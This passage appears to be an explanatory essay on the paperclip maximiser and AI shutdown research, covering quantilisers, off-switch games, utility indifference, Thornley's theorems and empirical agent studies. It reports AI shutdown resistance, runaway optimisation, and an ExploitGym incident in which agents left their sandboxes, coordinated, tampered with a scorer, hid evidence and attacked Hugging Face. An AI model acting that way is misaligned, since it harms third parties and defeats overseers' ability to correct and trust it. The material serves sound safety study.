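expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm ÷ q

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for making paperclips. One causes a disaster with a harm of 1 and the rest do no harm, so a plan drawn at random has an expected harm of 0.001. In the worst case, the disastrous plan also makes the most paperclips, so the quantiliser always keeps it among the plans it picks from.

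| q | Plans it chooses from | Largest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

The AI does what people would do when *q* is 1, and takes the best of the 1,000 plans, as a maximiser would, when *q* is 0.001. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantiliser.

A quantiliser handles the order for 32 paperclips well. Nearly everyone who had to make them would succeed without turning the Earth into sensors to check the result. If the designers had the quantiliser pick at random from the best half of these ordinary plans, the tiny risk of a disastrous one would at most double. The quantiliser would also be unlikely to hand the work to a maximiser, provided that ordinary plans rarely include doing so.

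Harder tasks need a smaller *q*. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantiliser has to choose from about the best millionth of plans to have a good chance of success. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cause a disaster, the chance of that disaster is then at most 0.1%, which may be acceptable. If one in a million would cause it, the limit is 100%, so it offers no protection. A quantiliser is therefore useful only if ordinary people would be much more likely to succeed at the task than to cause the disaster. Designers may not know either probability, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how they should estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

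MIRI also acknowledges that the risk builds up over repeated choices. An AI with a 1% risk of disaster at each choice has a 63% risk over 100 independent choices, compared with about 10% for people whose risk at each choice is 0.1%. The designers could have the AI choose one whole plan at the start, but they would then need a collection of ordinary plans that each covered everything from the first order of wire to the last paperclip.

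The guarantee can also fail if ordinary actions have benefits that the AI's score leaves out. Suppose nine out of ten factory managers make their factories safer, each benefiting the public by 1 point. The tenth ignores safety and harms the public by 9 points, but makes the most paperclips. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantiliser that copies the most productive tenth does 9 points of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilisers keep a weaker guarantee, still the best available, if such hidden benefits have an upper limit. If the benefits have no upper limit but the hidden harms do, either copying people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, quantilisers have no guarantee.

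Carey also tried quantilisers in three simple simulations, each with a score that didn't match what the designer wanted. Systems that maximised the score did badly at the real task in all three. A car between two hills was meant to reach the finish quickly but earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. A one-legged robot was meant to hop along without falling but earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned over until it fell. A pinball player earned the usual points, so it trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely, which Carey didn't want it to do.

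The quantilisers beat these maximisers every time, but they didn't consistently beat a system that simply copied human players. A quantiliser that learned from the best 1% of the robot demonstrations did much better than the copier, while those that used larger fractions hardly improved on it. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than the copier in the other two simulations, including the pinball game, the only one in which they had a theoretical guarantee. Carey's quantilisers also only approximated the method that the theorems describe, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations. The results support copying people over maximising a flawed score, but they are only weak evidence that quantilising adds much to copying.

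No one has shown how to apply quantilisation to a superintelligence. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### What does the halting problem show?

Some people suspect that the *halting problem* rules out any reliable stop condition. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this correctly in every case.

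*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. The paper describes a program that first runs another program, T, which has no contact with the outside world, and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. The combined program does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, which Turing proved no test can do for every T.

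The proof is sound, but it concerns a test that has to work for *every* program. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, the halting problem doesn't rule out predicting whether a particular program will stop. A program that only counts to ten, for example, will stop. Designers can also run any program, however complicated, inside another that ends it after a million steps. They then know the whole thing will stop, even if they don't understand the inner program.

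The AI with 32 paperclips keeps checking because another check has a higher expected score than halting. Its designers can work that out in advance, so Turing's result doesn't explain over-verification either. They would have the same problem even with a perfect test for halting.

The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that lets every harmless program run and stops every harmful one. It allows a cautious gatekeeper that runs only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. Engineers already use such proofs for restricted classes of software, such as programs for scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think this can't help with a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world and have to be able to run any program. They may be right that nobody could prove such a system safe, but that is a judgement about how hard the proof would be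 and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, one user suggested asking an AI to produce the proof and giving people only a small, simple program to check it. Another warned that even a correct proof might not cover every case people care about. For instance, it is easy to prove that the AI's program will end after a million steps, but that proof doesn't apply to machines the AI has already built. If the AI spent those steps launching self-copying space probes that make paperclips, the probes would keep going after the program stopped.

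## Could people simply switch it off?

Knight's staff could have ended the trading by disconnecting the servers, because the program would have done nothing to prevent this. People can stop any runaway program this way once they know where it is running. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said people might keep intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he still found the prospect of such machines humbling and a cause for anxiety.

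Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, says that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response he hears from AI researchers. He compares this to saying that we can beat AlphaGo at Go just by putting stones on the right squares, because a superintelligent machine will already have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. An objective that the machine would fail to achieve if it were off is enough to make it do this, even without a survival instinct.

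His answer assumes that the machine is better than people at this contest. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, as a case where it isn't. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. With a more powerful AI, it also depends on what the AI wants, because the AI could disable the switch, copy itself to other servers, make threats or promises, or hide whatever might make people want to switch it off.

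A paperclip maximiser that expected to lose such a contest would leave the switch alone, as the earlier calculation showed. People could therefore switch it off while it was weak, but at that stage it would look like a good factory manager and they would have little reason to. This is why much of the research on shutdown aims to design an AI that has no wish to resist, rather than a switch it can't reach.

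### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. It can take a particular action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which it is.

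| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting the human control the switch. If the human presses it, that shows the action would have been bad, so the robot is better off not taking it.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, letting the human decide is worth:

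0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring to the human is better than acting at once only if the human's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours acting will defer only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99% sure of the action, it would override a human who erred 2% of the time.

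Sometimes we would want a robot to override people who try to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain of its goal will override people too, unless it thinks their judgement is perfect. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

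The AI's uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

The paperclip maximiser gains nothing from deferring to people, because its goal is different from theirs. Suppose it has a plan that would make a million paperclips, and it expects a 40% chance that people will veto the plan. If it acts at once, it can expect 1,000,000 paperclips. If it lets people decide, it can expect 600,000. People would veto the plan because it was bad for them, which is no evidence that it would make fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has reason to treat the off switch only as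 a hazard.

### Making an AI indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues call an AI *corrigible* if it tolerates, or preferably assists, people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

They didn't want to do this by penalising bad behaviour, because the AI would still have a reason to look for something harmful that the penalties didn't cover. If a toaster design burns the bread, they say, the answer isn't to add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

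Researchers have studied a simpler problem, an AI with one shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, but shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press. Giving the AI one score for its normal work and another for shutting down after a press doesn't reliably achieve this. Suppose it expects 100 points from normal work. If shutting down is worth 50, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A score of exactly 100 would work at first, but if the AI then found cheaper steel and expected 200 points from normal work, it would again have a reason to keep people away from the button.

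Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to keep the two sides equal. In Armstrong (2010), *Utility indifference*, he imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. In Soares and colleagues' version, the AI receives compensation when someone presses the button:

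score after a press = shutdown score + expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Suppose the AI expects 100 points from normal work and 1 point for shutting down properly. If the button is pressed, it gets 99 points in compensation plus 1 for shutting down, which also makes 100, so it has no reason to make a press more or less likely. Nothing it does after the press changes the compensation, so it can still earn the other point by shutting down.

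Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this. First, the AI has no reason to keep the button working on anything else it builds, because it is compensated for any points it would lose in a shutdown. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even the smallest delay to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

The other fault is that the AI acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive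 after bad news, so that people would press the button. If it expected people to shut it down after very good news, such as a sudden jump in paperclip production, it would have a reason to persuade them beforehand not to.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about choices might fix the second fault, but that the first was harder because it came from the compensation itself. They concluded that the problem was still wide open.

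Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose making shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button, and nobody would be hurt. They think the risk that it would manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. But to get any work out of it, its owners would have to keep the button out of its reach, which would give it a reason to manipulate them.

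### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked how much the difficulty depends on the AI being a strict maximiser. He proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. The theorems use conditions that look harmless, such as that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

The first theorem is, roughly, that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. This assumes that the agent has no separate objection to interfering with the button.

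The second suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may have a short run or a long one, and may find between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It must then prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

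The third theorem links an agent's patience to how much it will give up to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it considers being on tomorrow but finding nothing no better than being off, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent, which is generally more useful, would give up even more.

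Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when an unusually good opportunity arises.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down. He points out that his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent request might similarly persuade an AI that carrying on would be disastrous, and an AI that cared about people's wishes might comply just because they wanted it to. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an AI always do what people want, but Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, and it is no danger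 to him. Some current AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions have greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that an AI with some concern for people would ignore an urgent warning. But a paperclip maximiser has no such concern. It would treat a request to shut down only as a sign that somebody was about to press the button, which would make resistance more urgent.

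### An AI that doesn't care how long it runs

Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer a long life with many paperclips to an equally long one with few, but it has no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley takes a lack of preference to mean that the agent would choose between the two at random.

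People have gaps like this in their preferences too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. The agent's gaps are wider, because no improvement to one option is ever large enough to make the agent prefer it to the other.

Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent will be *neutral*, which means that it never pays a cost just to change how likely it is to shut down at one time rather than another. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

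| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it shuts down early | 1 (90% chance) | 0 (10% chance) |
| Paperclips if it shuts down late | 3 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each time of shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both rows, so it allows shutdown. It doesn't choose at random here, because either option could lead to either time of shutdown. The proposal is very attractive because it works even when the developers have given the agent a terrible goal.

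Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying tax: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out the higher risk of jail if you don't pay. A neutral agent likewise ignores the effect of its choices on how long it can keep working.

Thornley gives an example of this himself. An agent that earns money for its user can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it will be is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it a dollar more no matter when it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain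 it not to steal. That is a good answer when the harm is small and people notice it, but not when the first reckless act does permanent damage.

He answers more convincingly the worry that neutral agents wouldn't make long-term investments. They still can, because they behave like a person who is certain that their actions won't affect when they die. Such a person would still save for next year if they would probably live to see it.

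Some of the faults of indifference remain. A neutral agent may still manage the news by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown if a coin lands heads. Thornley expects this to be rare, because the agent has to commit resources before it sees how the coin lands. A neutral agent could also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that training a different kind of agent would give the first one its own alignment problem, as Salib argued. A neutral agent also wouldn't use resources to hide such a project, so people would have a better chance of noticing it.

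In *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the training method on two small language models, giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They then offered the models choices in which delaying shutdown meant giving something up. The average probability of making that sacrifice fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. This is encouraging because the training hadn't included such choices, but a fully neutral agent would never make the sacrifice.

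Developers would also have to train neutrality into an AI before it could resist them. A paperclip maximiser that already preferred long runs would expect the training to result in fewer paperclips, so it would have the same reason to prevent the training as to disable the switch. Thornley thinks neutrality is simple enough for developers to get right the first time, after which they could correct the AI's other goals as often as needed. They would still have to notice the problem, because a neutral paperclip maker would go on using up steel, or anything else it could reach, until somebody switched it off.

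## Do present AI systems behave like runaway maximisers?

Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, but companies now use language models as *AI agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that receives a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, and uses tools such as web browsers. It repeats this "until the goal is achieved or a stopping condition is met". An AI agent might therefore miss the point where it should stop, or pursue its goal by means that nobody intended.

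An agent that misses its stopping point should keep repeating itself, as Knight's trading program did, while one pursuing a goal should adapt when something gets in its way. Researchers have found examples of both, along with failures that fit neither description.

### Pushing one quantity without limit

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities within limits. Two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, played each of four simple text games ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model received the full history, including its scores, and replied with one or two numbers.

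In the easiest game, the model had to keep a level near a target by choosing how much to add, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Both models mostly succeeded. They did much worse when they had to manage two levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to a level that was already too high and finished 227 above the target. In another, it added 15 at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level was 10,984 above the target.

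The model wasn't maximising its score, though its behaviour looks like runaway maximisation. It gained one point for each unit it added, but when the level was more than ten units above the target, it lost ten points for every unit above the target. At step 99 it gained 325 points and lost nearly 110,000. To maximise its score, it should have added nothing and waited for the random changes, which tended to lower the level.

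Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake in a game with two stocks, where it could add ten units per step. Each extra unit was worth less as a stock grew, and the model lost points if the stocks became unequal. It divided the units at first, but from step 11 onwards it put all ten into the same stock. By the end, one stock held 1,076 units and the other 154. The last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the smaller stock, and the model lost 460 points for the imbalance. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions reduced such failures but didn't eliminate them.

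Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the models' failures followed a pattern that resembled runaway optimisation, so confusion alone doesn't explain them. They suggest that a model might copy its own recent answers, or default to "more is better" when uncertain. Its training might also have added up its aims in a way that favoured one at the expense of the rest.

Copying seems the best explanation for the additions that rose by five, since a language model would naturally continue a series that began 15, 20, 25. In a game about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini ended up taking two, three and four units in rotation while the stock stayed at its maximum. Copying would also explain this pattern, which served no goal.

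These failures fit a missing stop condition better than goal pursuit. The models respected the limits at first but later acted as if there were none. But the games put no obstacles in the models' way, so we can't tell whether they would have looked for a way round one. The results also differ from the paperclip story, where the danger comes from having only one goal, because these models coped well with one target and badly with two.

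Both models are now old, and the paper gives examples of runaway behaviour without an overall failure rate. In a newer study of a related kind of breakdown, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave agents long tasks in a simulated world. They varied the world's size, how often it changed and how many steps the task took. The agents succeeded consistently up to a certain difficulty, then failed consistently when the task became slightly harder, because they had lost track of the state of the world. Stronger models coped with harder tasks before failing, but their performance still fell suddenly. An agent that has lost track of the world may stop too early, carry on too long or do something irrelevant, so this failure fits neither a missing stop condition nor the pursuit of a wrong goal.

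### Agents that don't know when to stop

The closest match to a runaway program comes from teams of AI agents that divide a job between them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 records of such teams. The teams ran on seven popular software frameworks and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 12.4% of the failures, agents did not recognise that the task was finished. In another 15.7%, they repeated steps they had already completed.

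Newer models still repeat themselves. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same classification to agents that carry out investigations and counts 86 cases of repetition for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. But repetition isn't always a fault. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, perhaps because an agent exploring a problem has good reason to revisit some steps.

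How people set up the agents also matters. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition depends on the agents sharing one process, so it doesn't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own private record of the work. Teams with private records have other problems, including stopping too early.

These cases support the view that an AI can keep running because of an ordinary fault, without having a strange goal. An AI agent often has to judge whether a report is complete or a piece of software works, and a designer can't write that test in one line, as they could for a program that counts to ten. The designer can still end a loop with a step or spending limit set outside the model.

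### Do models seek survival or resources as a means?

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, described the empirical evidence for instrumental goals in AI as limited. Some experiments that seem to address the question show something else.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which models had to travel north to complete a simple task. Nearly all of them completed it when the route was safe. When the researchers put lethal poison in the way, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it only 33.3% of the time. Three larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed it every time.

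The paper calls this evidence of genuine survival instincts. The behaviour is poor evidence of instrumental convergence, because the models that turned back protected themselves at the expense of their task, as a character in a story might. The larger models risked destruction to finish the task. The identical figures for four models also suggest that each model was tested only a few times.

Another test put a version of the paperclip story to a model. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions that AIs and robots make in 824 books, films and television programmes, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and turn them into questions. In one question, the model being tested was told to imagine that it was an AI built to optimise paperclip production and could convert all atoms, including people, into paperclips. It was then given seven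 possible courses of action.

Human voters and Google's Gemini, which was given a list of written rules called a constitution, both rejected the two options that put paperclips above everything else. Gemini approved of asking its creators for clarification and of looking for production methods that harmed nobody. Across all the questions that people had voted on, the model agreed with them 79.4% of the time without the rules and 95.8% with them. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with the voters only 21.2% of the time.

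Like the GPT-4o answer that Thorstad reported, this is weak evidence about a model's motives. It also doesn't show how the model would behave at work, where nobody would point out the harm and offer it a list of better options.

The researchers also tried prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Agreement with the voters then fell to 23.3% without the rules, but was 92.3% with them. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't change its final goal when given different instructions. The model's answers depended heavily on its instructions, which fits Heylighen's view that language models have no drives of their own. But this also means that whoever writes the instructions could make the model choose the harmful option.

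### Consistent or erratic?

A system with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, whereas a confused one should fail in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which of these better describes the failures of capable models. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how much its answers differ between attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose three machines repeatedly receive an order for ten paperclips:

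| Paperclips made | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 12 or 16, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The machine that always makes 14 behaves as if it had the wrong target. The one that makes either 6 or 14 averages the right number but gets every order wrong.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software and questions about an AI's attitude to its own survival. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

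On every kind of task, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit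 of a wrong goal.

Several people objected on LessWrong. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* points out that incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost completely incoherent, yet it would hardly ever go wrong. One commenter added that unpredictability can be a sign of skill. Good rock-paper-scissors players vary their moves on purpose, and the measure could count that as incoherence.

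In reply, the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure of how consistent a model's errors are across separate attempts. They also agreed that some of their wording had exaggerated the implications for superintelligence, and revised their blog post. They stood by their finding that errors are less consistent on longer tasks.

The link between longer reasoning and inconsistency may have a different explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the inconsistency may come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. Splitting the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones doesn't rule this out.

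The inconsistent failures may not all have the same cause either. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it knew, one that never checks for a danger, and one that understands the situation but has bad values. The post predicts that most of the inconsistency comes from losing track, and proposes testing this by repeating the important information just before the agent decides. If the agent then does the right thing, bad values didn't cause the failure. Nobody seems to have run this test on the paper's data, but the prediction fits the BioBlue runs in which a model began well and later ignored its target.

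Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the paperclip story. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believed that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right things. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will get closer to that wrong thing, and its errors will become more consistent. A factory owner who asks for as many paperclips as possible makes this kind of mistake. The study therefore gives some reason to expect erratic failures when people specify a goal well, but little reassurance about goals they specify badly.

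### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents did pursue a consistent aim that nobody had given them. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into practice programs and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proved they had succeeded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

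Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and found a way to leave messages for the others on a shared system. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a method of producing the flags without doing the tasks.

After reading about the test, the agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they didn't simply hand in the flags. They spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked, interfere with it and hide the evidence in their records. Some found a way into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.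 Other agents wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing systems they could use.

This incident looks much more like goal pursuit than a missing stop condition. When the agents thought one route was closed, they looked for another, like the painter who presses a button when that makes more things look blue. They sought information, access and control over their own assessment because these would help them pass. Those are instrumental goals in Bostrom's sense, and nobody had told the agents to pursue them.

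The incident also partly resembles over-verification. Passing a test is a bounded goal, and the agents already had what they needed to achieve it. Much of the harm came from their efforts to make sure their answers would count. But unlike Bostrom's AI, which acts on a tiny remaining doubt, these agents thought they were likely to fail.

Limits on individual agents did not end the project. The agent that started the message board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. Others deliberately finished their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. That doesn't look like a strong desire to survive, but some of these agents may have had little to lose, since agents that had seen a flag expected the scorer to disqualify them and so called themselves "poisoned".

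Not all the agents put passing the test above everything else. A reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, that one agent read about the attack, judged it malicious and stayed out. Another had found a way into Hugging Face but rejected a plan to trick people there. An agent that cared only about its score would have refused only if it expected joining in to lower that score.

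We know less about why the agents behaved like this. The investigators could study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the causes. They couldn't question the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. They also had so many records that they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read them, and it sometimes made the agents' conduct sound better than it was.

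The test itself probably contributed. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the practice programs were impossible to break into by the intended method, and one reader of the report remarked that impossible tasks reliably make AIs cheat. Fourie distinguishes between an AI that seeks certain means because its goal requires them and one that seeks them because its training, instructions and surroundings happen to combine in an unlucky way. Any agent that wants to pass has a reason to learn about the scorer, but this one might never have attacked anyone without an impossible task, a mistaken belief about the scorer and a shared system to leave messages on.

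### Why present models are different, and still risky

A year before the attack, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argued in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that language models are very different from the machine in Bostrom's story. Like Heylighen, they thought the models pick up roughly human goals by imitating human writing. Better reasoning hasn't obviously turned the models into maximisers. Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 using up the world to keep recounting a pile of paperclips.

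Salib and Goldstein were less confident about models that receive a second stage of training, in which developers reward correct answers to problems that software can check, such as mathematics problems. A similar method produced AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes found incomprehensible. The pair warned that models trained this way might drift from the human goals they had learned by imitation.

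The Hugging Face attack makes that warning more credible. ExploitGym is a test that software can score, and the agents went to great lengths to score well while ignoring what the people who set the test wanted. The attack isn't proof, because the investigators didn't examine how OpenAI had trained the model. The agents also used human-sounding ideas, such as honour and fairness, when they discussed helping each other. A model can apparently keep much of what it learned from people and still break into somebody else's computers to get a better test score.

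Salib and Goldstein also worry that AIs could come into conflict with people even if their goals weren't strange. People steal and go to war when they compete for scarce resources, and AIs that resembled us might do the same, especially if they expected people to attack or disable them first. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest giving sufficiently capable AIs some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from cooperating.

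Such rights would do little to restrain a paperclip maximiser strong enough to take what it needed, since it would keep a contract only as long as that led to more paperclips. They might work better with AIs that have several goals and depend on people for some of them. But they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had nothing to trade for a better mark.
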